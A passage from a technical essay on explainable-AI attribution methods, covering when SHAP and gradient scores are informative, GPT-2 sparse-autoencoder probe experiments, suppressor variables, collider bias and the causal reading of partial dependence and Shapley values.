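One could reply that the theorem describes a worst case. It guarantees that any rule fails on some pair of models, but not that anyone would train such models. Model A's output rises with each card up to the third and then drops to 0 at the fourth, which a lender would probably notice.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examine how much this reply achieves. They start with the models that the user considers possible. Learning the prediction for one case narrows these to the ones that give that prediction, and learning the explanation narrows them further. The explanation is informative if there is a nonzero probability that, for a random sample of other cases, it rules out some pattern of predictions.

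By this definition, SHAP with marginal removal is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores for a case depend only on the average prediction and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the case. A deep enough tree can enclose any other case in its own tiny box and change that case's prediction without affecting the scores. SHAP is informative for trees of depth at most K, because they can make only a limited number of boxes.

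Gradients follow the same pattern, although Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not cover them because they are not complete. They are informative for linear functions, but ripples too small to notice in the predictions can make the slope at a point almost anything. Limiting how quickly the slope can change makes gradients informative again. For deep trees, a rule such as "income above 50,000 and no defaults leads to approval" is informative only if it has no exceptions, which is some support for explanations with a logical guarantee.

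SHAP fails even for additive models when their curves are deep trees, although it recovers each feature's term exactly. The score reveals the height of the curve at one value and nothing about the values next to it. The asthma term in the pneumonia model avoids this problem because asthma has only two values. If a share q of patients have asthma and the model is purely additive, the SHAP value for a patient with asthma is

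φ = (1 − q) [h(1) − h(0)]

so anyone who knows q can work out the full effect of asthma on the model's output.

These results partly support the reply, since the impossibility does not extend to simple models. But being informative is a weak requirement. The proof for shallow trees relies on a sample of more than 2ᴷ cases for a tree of depth K, which is over a million at depth 20. The user also has to know that the model is simple. A tree's depth is easy to look up, but it is much harder to establish a limit on how quickly a neural network's slope changes. Günther and colleagues recommend giving such information along with the explanation. They consider the problem less serious in exploratory analysis or debugging than in legal and safety-critical uses, where people need explanations they can rely on.

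In the other direction, being uninformative means that the explanation rules nothing out, which is compatible with making some models less likely. Consider the models f = ax + bx², for a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and a case with x = 1. The prediction is a + b and the average is b, so the SHAP score is a. The slope at the case is a + 2b. If a and b are independent draws from normal distributions with mean 0, and the spread of b is s times that of a, the score and the slope have opposite signs with probability

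arctan(2s) / π

The sign is wrong 6% of the time when s = 0.1, where the models are nearly straight, and 35% of the time when s = 1. An error rate of 35% is better than chance but too high to base advice on. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time for a simple class of polynomials of their own.

Attribution scores can mislead even when the model is smooth. Létoffé and colleagues extend their examples to a regression model that is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. So the worst case is not confined to bizarre models, but how close a particular network comes to it has to be tested.

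### Attributions for features inside a language model

Researchers can test this inside a network, where they can intervene on internal features as well as inputs. At each layer, a language model represents its text as lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Movva and colleagues used to describe texts, can translate each list h into a much longer one, a, and back again:

a = s(Wh + b)
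ĥ = Da + c

Training adjusts W, D, b and c so that the reconstruction ĥ is close to h, while the function s and the training procedure keep most entries of a at zero. Each entry of a is one feature, and the matching column of D is the direction it adds to the layer. A name based on the texts where a feature is active describes when the feature occurs, but not how it affects the model's output.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) tested whether attributions find the features a model uses. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, with a sparse autoencoder of 32,768 features at its seventh layer. They trained two small separate models, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review is positive. One probe was a logistic regression, and the other was a small neural network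 that used 116 of the features. They attributed the probes' predictions to the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies the slope by the feature's distance from a baseline.

They then measured the effect of each of the 116 features. They increased the feature's activity, converted the result back into GPT-2's activations, ran the rest of the model, and recorded how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and these effects, first using absolute values and then signed values.

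| Scores | Match with size of effect | Match with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Logistic regression: raw weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network: SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network: integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural network: gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The three methods agreed with one another much more closely than this. For the neural network, their rank correlations were 0.42 between SHAP and gradient × input, 0.62 between SHAP and integrated gradients, and 0.80 between the two gradient methods.

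SHAP values account exactly for the log-odds of a logistic regression, so the low figures in the first row do not mean that SHAP described the probes badly. One reason for them is that the researchers explained the probe but measured the effects in GPT-2. They did so deliberately, because they wanted to know what affects the language model's predictions. But a probe can use information that GPT-2 contains and does not use when predicting the next word.

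Another source is the averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed took the mean of each feature's signed scores over 2,000 sentences. For the logistic regression, this mean is

Φⱼ = wⱼ (mean of feature j in the 2,000 sentences − its mean in 100 background sentences)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight. Both groups of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the sign of the difference is largely a matter of chance. This is the same cancellation that makes mean SHAP values useless for screening features. A match near zero for direction is about what one would expect here, even from a perfect method, and the raw weights may have done better because they do not contain this factor.

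The results for individual sentences avoid the cancellation. Xie and Al-Moubayed took 100 sentences, switched off one active feature at a time and compared the effects with SHAP's scores for the same sentence. The average correlation for size was 0.20 with the logistic regression and 0.08 with the neural network. For direction it was 0.14 and 0.09. These correlations are still low but probably summarize the study more fairly, though the gap between probe and model still applies.

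Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that the cause of a change was known. When they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP ranked a feature whose activity had changed above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly. All of these results come from one small model, one layer and one task, and many of the individual correlations were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

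### Agreement between methods

When similar attribution methods pick out the same features, their agreement is weak evidence that the model uses those features. *An interpretable TimeMIL framework for fNIRS* (2026), a clinical study that distinguishes schizophrenia from bipolar disorder with light-based measurements of brain activity, applies integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP to its model and treats consistent results as a reason for more confidence in the measurement channels they identify. But Gradient SHAP is essentially integrated gradients averaged over many baselines, so the two would tend to agree whether or not they were right.

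The GPT-2 figures allow a rough calculation of how much agreement comes from being right. If two methods make unrelated errors, the correlation between them should equal the product of their correlations with the truth. SHAP and integrated gradients each matched the size of the measured effects at about 0.28, so they should have agreed at about

0.28 × 0.28 ≈ 0.08

The methods' attributions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with each other, so most of their agreement must come from something they share other than the measured effects. (The product rule behind this inference is exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for ranks.) For instance, all three methods compare a feature's activity with a background or baseline, so an unrepresentative background would distort them in similar ways. For the logistic regression, the methods agree perfectly because their three formulas reduce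 to the same expression.

Agreement between methods would be better evidence if they measured the same quantity in very different ways. Methods that measure different quantities can disagree even when each works correctly. For example, integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the credit for min(x₁, x₂) differently, though both follow their definitions. Researchers call disagreement between explanation methods the disagreement problem. Users need a specific question in mind to choose between the methods, and they can often check the answer to that question on the model.

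*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining a model with a different random seed can change which of two correlated features SHAP ranks first. Even when several explanations of the same model are reassuring, an auditor can't conclude from them that the model is harmless, because developers can make a harmful model look harmless in such explanations.

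## Features that a model uses although they are unrelated to the outcome

An explanation can correctly identify the features a model uses and still mislead someone who wants to know what the outcome depends on, because accurate models often need features that are unrelated to the outcome.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but equally common at every age. Age alone does not help predict the disease. But blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model can use a patient's age to determine whether their blood pressure is unusually high. Age is a suppressor variable here, because the model uses it to cancel irrelevant variation in another feature.

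### Scores for a suppressor

Let the outcome z and the noise d be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model has two features, x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d. The best predictor is f = x₁ − x₂, which always equals z. The best prediction from x₁ alone is x₁/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. The best prediction from x₂ alone is always 0, with a mean squared error of 1, so x₂ by itself does not help predict z.

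Consider a case with z = 1 and d = 2, so that x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and the prediction is 1. Under both removal rules, v(∅) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 1. Marginal removal replaces an unknown feature with values that average 0, so v({1}) = 3 and v({2}) = −2. The Shapley values are

φ₁ = ½(3 − 0) + ½(1 − (−2)) = 3
φ₂ = ½(−2 − 0) + ½(1 − 3) = −2

Under conditional removal, v({1}) is the expected value of z when x₁ = 3. Since z and d vary equally, the best guess assigns half of the 3 to each, so v({1}) = 1.5. Knowing only x₂ tells us nothing about z, so v({2}) = 0. This gives

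φ₁ = ½(1.5 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1.25
φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1.5) = −0.25

Both rules give a score to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome.

Haufe and colleagues call a method sound in this respect if it gives a feature a significant non-zero score only when the feature is associated with the outcome. They call this the statistical association property and list many methods that lack it, including LIME, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, permutation importance, partial dependence and SHAP with either rule. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to a case that alters its prediction, also lack it. In the example, the nearest input with an output of 0 is (2.5, 2.5), which changes x₂ as well as x₁.

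Much of the proof comes from *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023). The paper derives each method's scores for the best possible classifier on two features with correlated noise, so poor training cannot explain the scores. The table shows the results of several of these methods for the example above.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
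|---|---|---|
| Slope of the output (also partial dependence and, roughly, LIME) | 1 | −1 |
| Marginal Shapley value, or integrated gradients from (0, 0), in the case above | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional Shapley value in the case above | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Error added by retraining without the feature | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |
| FIRM | 0.71 | 0 |

The last two measures pass the test. Pattern is the covariance between a feature and the model's output, divided by the variance of the output. FIRM groups cases by the feature's value, averages the predictions in each group, and takes the standard deviation of these averages. Both give x₂ a score of 0 because the output, z, is unrelated to d.

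A version of Shapley values that divides up R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains, also passes Wilming and colleagues' test, but only with a shortcut that reuses the full model's weights. If we instead fit a new model for each set of features, R² is 0.5 for x₁ alone, 0 for x₂ alone and 1 for both, so x₂ receives a Shapley value of 0.25.

Looking only at the highest scores does not solve the problem, because if d varied ten times as much as z, the two marginal scores would differ in average size by only 0.5%.

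Simulations with more features give the same result as the algebra. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that permutation importance, SHAP and several other methods failed to reject suppressors, but adds that it is hard to estimate how much this matters in practice. In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) found apparent suppressors in a readable model of hospital deaths that, like the pneumonia model, was a sum of curves. Some features were uninformative about death but had curves that were not flat. Others were somewhat informative, but the model used them in the direction opposite to their association with death. A reader therefore cannot assume that every term matches a real association in the data, as the negative asthma term did in the pneumonia model. Clark and colleagues correct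 for this by refitting each curve to the outcome separately.

### Is the score wrong?

Haufe and colleagues conclude that methods without the statistical association property are unreliable for the purposes people use them for. A scientist looking for biomarkers, measurable signs of a disease, may waste an experiment on a suppressor. A doctor may reject a good model because the explanation highlights age for a disease unrelated to age.

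The model does use x₂. Changing x₂ from 2 to 0 in the example raises the output from 1 to 3, and the marginal score of −2 describes this dependence correctly. Chen and colleagues would call the score true to the model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) likewise recommends marginal Shapley values for debugging.

This reply is clearly right for some purposes. Suppose x₂ comes from a sensor that fails and reports 0 in every case. The output becomes z + d, and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, the same as predicting 0 for everyone. An engineer who had taken Pattern's score of 0 to mean that x₂ was not needed would have had no warning of this. Pattern can also give a high score to a feature that the model ignores. It gives income 0.8 for the lender that scores applicants only by postcode.

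Haufe and colleagues' criterion suits the search for biomarkers, since x₂ is not a sign of the disease. But a simple test of association between each feature and the outcome would also reject x₂, and it needs no model. The criterion can also reject features that help determine the outcome. In the earlier example where y = x₁x₂ and both features are +1 or −1, a method with the statistical association property must give both a score of 0, because neither alone is associated with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues mention that researchers hope to use these tools to discover unknown interactions between genes, but their criterion would hide an interaction as extreme as this one.

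Suppose a protected attribute such as sex acts as a suppressor in a hiring model because it affects a test result but not performance at work. The model may use the attribute only to remove its influence on the test result. In the numerical example, f = z does not vary with d. If a developer deleted x₂ and retrained the model, the prediction would become (z + d)/2, and people with the same z would get different predictions depending on d. A marginal score correctly shows that the model uses the attribute, but a fairness auditor also has to compare predictions between groups to learn what effect the attribute has.

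Haufe and colleagues question whether "using a feature" has a clear meaning in such cases. If d increases by 1 in reality, x₁ and x₂ both increase by 1 and the output stays the same. If someone types a higher number into the x₂ field, the output falls. These are different interventions, like raising an applicant's income and editing the income field, and the marginal score describes only the second. Neither side's criterion shows which feature to change in order to change z. The feature x₁ is associated with z, but z is a cause of x₁, so changing x₁ would not change z.

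It therefore makes sense to report whether a model uses a feature separately from whether that feature is associated with the outcome. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature salience* that combining a fitted model with a test of each feature on its own can distinguish suppressors from informative features, whether or not the model uses the informative ones.

### Collider bias

The conditional score of −0.25 comes from the order in which x₁ is revealed first. Knowing that x₁ = 3 gives a guess of 1.5 for z, and learning that d = 2 lowers the guess to 1. Although z and d are independent, they are associated among cases with the same x₁, since a larger d leaves less of x₁ for z to account for.

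A variable with two causes, like x₁, is a collider on the path between them. Looking only at cases where a collider has a particular value can make its causes appear related, which is called collider bias. The reverse problem, confounding, arises when we fail to take a common cause into account.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how this affects attributions with an invented blood test for diabetes. Patients have eaten breakfast before the test, and their glucose reading is

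G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate they ate, Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on who has diabetes. But for a patient with a reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is about 96% if C = 20 and about 3% if C = 60, because a large breakfast explains the high reading. The ordinary Shapley values of C are therefore negative for large breakfasts, which someone could misread as a sign that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

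Their second example uses body mass index (BMI), a glucose reading and a measure of average blood sugar. In the equations they chose, the risk of diabetes rises from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 38% at 40. Yet high BMI tends to get negative Shapley values, as if it lowered the risk. BMI and diabetes both raise average blood sugar, so an average blood sugar value of 21 is typical both of a person with diabetes and a BMI of 25 and of a person without diabetes and a BMI of 40. Among people with that value, those with a higher BMI are less likely to have diabetes.

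This association is real and useful for prediction, but it is not the relationship between BMI and diabetes in the whole population, or the effect of gaining weight. The Shapley value is easy to misread in this way because it averages the positive association of BMI alone with the negative ones that appear once the blood tests are known.

### Intervening on the context

Martin and Haufe's correction, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, observes the feature of interest but intervenes on the other features:

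φⱼ = Σ w(S) · (E[Y | xⱼ, do(x_S)] − E[Y | do(x_S)])

The sum uses the usual weights. Setting a collider from outside cuts it off from its causes, so its value no longer carries information about them. In the BMI example, changing the blood test results from outside would affect neither BMI nor diabetes. Every term in the sum then reduces to the association between BMI and diabetes alone, which is positive. In the breakfast example, C gets a score of 0.

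Applied to x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d, with x₂ as a cause of x₁, the method gives x₂ a score of 0. For x₁ the result is

φ₁ = ½(1.5 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1.25

The scores now add up to 1.25, but the prediction is 1. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their method's scores need not add up to the prediction, because the method treats the feature of interest differently from the other features.

For BMI and breakfast, examining each feature alone would give the same results. cc-Shapley has an advantage over that simpler approach when features interact. For y = x₁x₂ with values of +1 and −1, it gives each feature ½x₁x₂, whereas each feature alone appears irrelevant. (Martin and Haufe use values of 0 and 1, but then each feature predicts the outcome by itself.) Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets a score of 0 if the causal graph contains no path that could make it associated with the outcome.

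The scores describe the real outcome Y, not a particular model's output, so an engineer cannot use them to find out which inputs a model uses. They do not measure the effect of changing a feature either. The glucose reading gets a high score because diabetes raises it, but lowering the reading would not cure diabetes. Martin and Haufe also report that Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values, which use a causal graph differently, still give large breakfasts negative scores.

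Calculating cc-Shapley values requires knowing which variables affect which and assuming that there are no unmeasured common causes. Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems with eight features, using an algorithm to infer the causal graph from the data. When x₂ was mainly a collider between x₁ and the outcome, observing x₂ usually changed the coefficient of x₁ considerably, but intervening on x₂ left it almost the same as when x₁ was considered alone. The test was favourable because the simulated data had the linear effects and non-normal noise that the algorithm requires.

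They also used measurements of eight proteins with a published causal graph, and tried to predict the level of one protein, PKA, from the others. Another protein, PKC, had a slightly positive association with PKA when considered alone. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This fits the theory, but nobody knows the correct scores for these proteins. The researchers also calculated both kinds of score on data generated from equations they had fitted to the assumed graph, so an error in the graph would not have shown up.

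The method also requires a lot of computation, because it fits models for every set of other features. With 20 features, there are 524,288 such sets for each feature. The method does not work directly on images, because the same pixel shows different things in different pictures.

### Watermarks in images

An attribution for an image may highlight part of the picture only because that part is bright or has sharp edges. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to an image classifier that recognised horses, and the method highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common on pictures of horses, so the method appeared to have found something the classifier had learned.

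Clark and colleagues tested this interpretation with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the data. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. They then explained every network's predictions for the same test images, with and without the watermark, using five attribution methods. For each image they calculated

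average importance in the watermark area / average importance in the whole image

This ratio was about 2 for images with a watermark and about 1 for images without it, whichever version the network had learned from. It would have been highest for networks trained on the first version if attributions mainly reflected what is informative, and it would have differed between the second and third versions if they reflected suppression. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative or balanced during training explained only 2% or 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, also highlighted the watermark.

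The networks themselves had learned different things. Those trained with the informative watermark had an accuracy of 0.92, measured as for the pneumonia model, on images like those they were trained on, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on balanced watermarks scored about 0.89 on both kinds of image.

A second experiment changed the lightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods assigned lightness a larger share of importance for brightened images and a smaller share for darkened ones, even though both changes were equally common in training.

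An explanation that gives high importance to an uninformative watermark may still be faithful. Networks that had never seen a watermark scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.87 on balanced ones, so the watermark affected their outputs. These networks also gave it the highest importance, which suggests that novelty plays a part as well as salience. Clark and colleagues did not report how much each output changed when they added the watermark, which would have been a more direct test of faithfulness.

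Their experiment with inverted colours is harder to reconcile with the usual reading of these maps. They recoded the images so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white, and trained new networks that were about as accurate as the earlier ones. Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation now assigned less importance to the watermark area when the watermark was present. So did integrated gradients for networks that had seen watermarks in training.

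This may be because integrated gradients multiplies the output's sensitivity to a pixel by the pixel's distance from a baseline, which is often 0. Suppose a network's output changes by w for each unit of brightness. A pixel with brightness 0.9 gets a score of 0.9w under the usual coding. Under the inverted coding, its value is 0.1 and its score is −0.1w, a ninth of the size, although the picture and the prediction are the same. Both scores are correct, but the first is relative to a black picture and the second to a white one. Someone looking only at the highlighted pixels would probably not realise that a baseline had been chosen.

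The experiments used one type of network and the methods' default settings, and did not control how informative the animals were. They still show that a highlighted watermark is weak evidence that a network has learned a shortcut. The fall in accuracy from 0.92 to 0.79 on balanced images is much stronger evidence, and measuring it required no attribution method.

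## From a model's predictions to the effects of actions

An explanation can be wrong about what would happen if someone acted on it, even if it is perfectly faithful and the model is accurate and relies on no watermark or suppressor.

Suppose z is the severity of an infection, and the outcome y, the length of a hospital stay on some scale, equals z. The hospital doesn't record z, but it has a thermometer reading x = z + e, where e is measurement noise. Let z and e be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the variance in x comes from z, so the best prediction of y from x is f = x/2. The partial dependence curve is a line with slope 0.5, and the Shapley value is x/2 under either removal rule. Both describe the model correctly, since raising x by 1 raises the prediction by 0.5. But raising x by warming the thermometer would not change y, the length of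 the stay.

The reading is not a suppressor. Its correlation with the outcome is 0.71, and Haufe and colleagues would have no objection to giving it a high score. The difficulty is that quite different causal stories produce exactly the same data:

| What happens in reality | Equations | Best model | Effect on y of raising x by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden variable causes both | x = z + e, y = z | x/2 | 0 |
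| The outcome causes the feature | x = y + e | x/2 | 0 |
| The feature causes the outcome | y = x/2 + e′ | x/2 | 0.5 |

If x has a variance of 2 and e′ has a variance of 0.5 in the last row, all three rows have the same variances and covariance. These fully determine the distribution of normally distributed variables with mean 0, so any method that uses only the model and the data must give the same answer for all three rows.

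### When a partial dependence curve shows a causal effect

Reading an explanation as the effect of an action thus takes an assumption from outside the data. For partial dependence, the statisticians Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie identified what is needed in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2021). Let X be the feature of interest and C all the other features, so that the height of the curve at a is the average of f(a, c) over the values c in the data. Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard formula in causal inference, is

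E[Y | do(X = a)] = Σ E[Y | X = a, C = c] · P(C = c)

where the sum runs over all values c. The curve matches this, apart from sampling error, if f(a, c) is close to E[Y | X = a, C = c], the average outcome among cases with those features. So the curve shows a causal effect if the model estimates this average well and C satisfies the back-door criterion, which has two parts:

- No feature in C is an effect of X, whether direct or indirect.
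- C blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X.

A path is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point. C blocks a path if it contains a variable on that path that is not a collider. A path with a collider is already blocked, as long as C contains neither the collider nor any of its effects.

In the thermometer example, the path x ← z → y starts with an arrow into x, and z is not among the features, so the path is open. If the hospital measured z and trained a new model, the best prediction would be z itself, and the curve for x would be flat, which is correct because changing x does not affect y.

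Partial dependence combines each value of X with the same mix of other features, even when the features are correlated. When we estimate the effect of an action, this step removes confounding, although it also creates the impossible cases that made it look like a defect earlier. For the estimate to be right, the model has to be accurate for rare combinations too, and we cannot use the data to check its accuracy for combinations that never occur.

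The criterion can hold for one feature of a model and fail for another. In the physicians' account of the pneumonia data, asthma and severity both affect care, and all three affect death. Suppose the hospital had recorded all three. The curve for care would show the effect of treatment, because the other features, asthma and severity, satisfy the criterion. The criterion fails for asthma because the other features include care, which is a mediator, a step on the causal path from asthma to death. The curve for asthma would compare patients who received the same care, so it would show the direct harm of asthma but leave out the benefit that comes through faster treatment.

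If the hospital had recorded care but not severity, even the estimate of this direct effect would be wrong. Patients without asthma are mostly admitted to intensive care because they are severely ill, while patients with asthma may be admitted because of their asthma. Within intensive care, the patients with asthma would then be less ill on average and die less often. Asthma could still look protective, although the model included care, which the physicians had used to explain the original result.

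No test on the same data can settle whether C blocks all the paths. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) describes the absence of hidden confounders as "untestable from observational data alone". The paper's method applies causal inference to an easier problem, how a model's inputs affect its output, where one can check the answer by running the model.

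### A simulated subscription business

Showing how these conditions fail in practice requires a case in which the true effects are known. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues at Microsoft, including SHAP co-creator Scott Lundberg, simulate 10,000 customers of a subscription business. They train a gradient-boosted model to predict from eight features whether a customer will renew. The model is not given two other variables that affect renewal, which are how much the customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer has run into.

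SHAP ranks the discount, ad spending and the number of bugs reported as the three most important features. None of the three has the effect on renewal that its SHAP values suggest.

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Larger discounts, fewer renewals | Small increase |
| Ad spending | More spending, more renewals | None |
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None |
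| Sales calls | More calls, more renewals | A larger increase than SHAP shows |
| Regional economy | Better economy, more renewals | About what SHAP shows |

Customers' need for the product, which is unmeasured, confounds the effects of both bug reports and discounts on renewal. Customers who need the product more tend to use it more, run into more bugs, report them, and renew. Sales staff offer the largest discounts to customers who seem least interested. In the simulation's code, the largest possible discount, 50%, adds 0.175 to the log-odds of renewal, while one extra unit of need, about one standard deviation, adds 1.26. The discount therefore helps the model predict renewal much more as a sign of low need than as an inducement.

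The model misjudges the effect of ad spending for a different reason. Ad spending depends only on monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade, and the model has both as features, so the back-door criterion holds. A perfect predictor would ignore ad spending. But the training procedure favours simple models, and ad spending summarises two real causes of renewal in one column, so the model relies on it. The model therefore fails the requirement to estimate the average outcome well. This mistake is also harder to notice. A manager would question advice to introduce more bugs, but might well raise the advertising budget and, as Dillon and colleagues point out, discover the mistake only when renewals did not increase.

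Sales calls affect renewal partly through mediators. In the simulation, each call adds 0.035 to the log-odds of renewal directly. It also creates one more interaction with the customer, which adds 0.105, and raises the customer's need by 0.1, which adds 0.126, for a total of about 0.27. A model that includes the number of interactions holds it fixed, so the effect it assigns to calls leaves out the 0.105. Usage, discounts and bug reports all reflect need, so holding them fixed removes part of the 0.126 as well. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values came closer to the true effect. This works because nothing in the simulation influences how many calls a customer receives, so there are no back-door paths to block.

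The estimated effect of the regional economy needs no correction, because the regional economy is independent of the other features and of the hidden variables. Dillon and colleagues say such independence is uncommon in real data unless someone has run an experiment.

### What double machine learning repairs

For ad spending, Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, which estimates the effect of one chosen feature. One model predicts the feature from its possible confounders, and another predicts the outcome from the same confounders. Let x̃ᵢ and ỹᵢ be what these predictions leave unexplained in case i. The estimated effect is the slope of one remainder on the other:

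θ = Σ x̃ᵢỹᵢ / Σ x̃ᵢ²

In the thermometer example, if the hospital had measured z, the remainder of x would be the noise e and the remainder of y would be 0, so the slope would correctly be 0. For ad spending, with the other seven features as possible confounders, the method gave no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

When applied to the discount, the method estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect is positive. Need is not in the data, so neither model can subtract it. Likewise, when z is unmeasured in the thermometer example, there is nothing to subtract, and the slope is 0.5, as the explanation of the model suggested.

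The user also has to choose the confounders. Controlling for interactions would hide part of the effect of sales calls, just as including them in the predictive model did. Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to control for a feature when in doubt, because controlling wrongly tends to hide or split real effects, while failing to control tends to create false ones. But in Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, holding average blood sugar fixed made a high body mass index look protective. The advice is safest for variables whose values were determined before the feature's value was.

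For the discount and the bug reports, the remaining option is to find or create some randomness. The company could assign discounts at random, so that they no longer depend on need. Where it cannot assign something directly, it may be able to encourage it, for instance by emailing a random half of its customers about a new product feature. If the email affects renewal only by getting people to use the feature, dividing the difference in renewal rates between the two halves by the difference in usage rates gives the effect of using the feature on the customers whom the email persuaded. If customers qualify for a benefit above a fixed revenue, the company can compare those just above and just below that threshold. If a change reaches different groups at different times, it can compare how their renewal rates change. Each design replaces the assumption of no hidden confounders with another that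 is usually easier to defend.

### Shapley values with a causal graph

Another line of research builds causal knowledge into the explanation. Heskes and colleagues define causal Shapley values by changing the meaning of v(S):

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The formula resembles the one Janzing and colleagues use to justify marginal removal, but here do(·) refers to the real variables, not the model's input fields, so setting an applicant's income may change their postcode. Each step in the average splits into a direct effect, from putting the feature's value into the model, and an indirect effect, from the shift that setting the feature causes in the features that are still unknown.

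The table shows what the graph adds for the lender that scores applicants only by postcode. Income and postcode have a correlation of 0.8, and the applicant is one standard deviation above average on both. The table applies the scheme in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, a set of slides by Bucur, who co-authored the method.

| Relationship | Effect on the score of raising real income from 0 to 1 | Causal Shapley value of income | Asymmetric causal Shapley value of income |
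|---|---|---|---|
| Income affects postcode | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Postcode affects income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A common cause affects both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Causal Shapley values can tell these cases apart, while marginal and conditional values cannot. But when income affects postcode, they give income a score of 0.4, which is only half of its effect of 0.8. This is because the postcode comes first in half of the orders, and once it is fixed, setting the income doesn't change the prediction. The asymmetric version, which adapts an idea of Christopher Frye and colleagues, gives income the full 0.8 because it uses only orders in which causes come before their effects.

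Heskes and colleagues have the user arrange the features in groups, from earlier to later causes, rather than supply a complete graph. The user also states for each group whether its members are related through a common cause or by affecting one another. In their example, a model predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington from the date and the weather, and they let the season affect the weather. On two days in October and December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. Marginal values gave almost the same temperature-based explanation for both days. Causal values also credited the season, and they differed between the days because 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanations more natural and support this view with psychological theories of how people explain events. They had no correct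 scores to compare the values with, and they call for user studies.

These values still explain the model. In the thermometer example there is only one feature, so v({x}) = f(x) and the causal Shapley value is x/2, however well the user understands infections. A graph of the features cannot correct for confounding between a feature and the outcome, because the outcome does not appear in the formula. Like cc-Shapley, a related method called do-Shapley replaces f(X) with the real outcome Y, and it gives the thermometer reading a score of 0.

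Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, compared do-Shapley and causal Shapley values on random simulated systems with five features. They gave both methods the true graph and equations, then correlated the scores with the real effects of intervening on each feature. Across five types of system, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.98 for do-Shapley and 0.52 to 0.77 for causal Shapley values. Scoring each feature by its plain correlation with the outcome, which requires no graph, did about as well as causal Shapley values, at 0.55 to 0.67. These results show that causal Shapley values provide little information about the outcome, though they don't count against using them to explain a prediction.

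### Attributing a prediction to arrows

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, assign credit to the arrows of the graph instead of the features. Their method, DAG-SHAP, intervenes by fixing the value that a feature passes along one arrow while leaving its other arrows alone. It averages over all orders in which the arrows leading into a feature come before those leading out of it. A feature's score is the sum of the credit assigned to its outgoing arrows. If income affects postcode in the lender example, the arrow from income to postcode receives 0.8 and the arrow from postcode to score receives the remaining 0.2.

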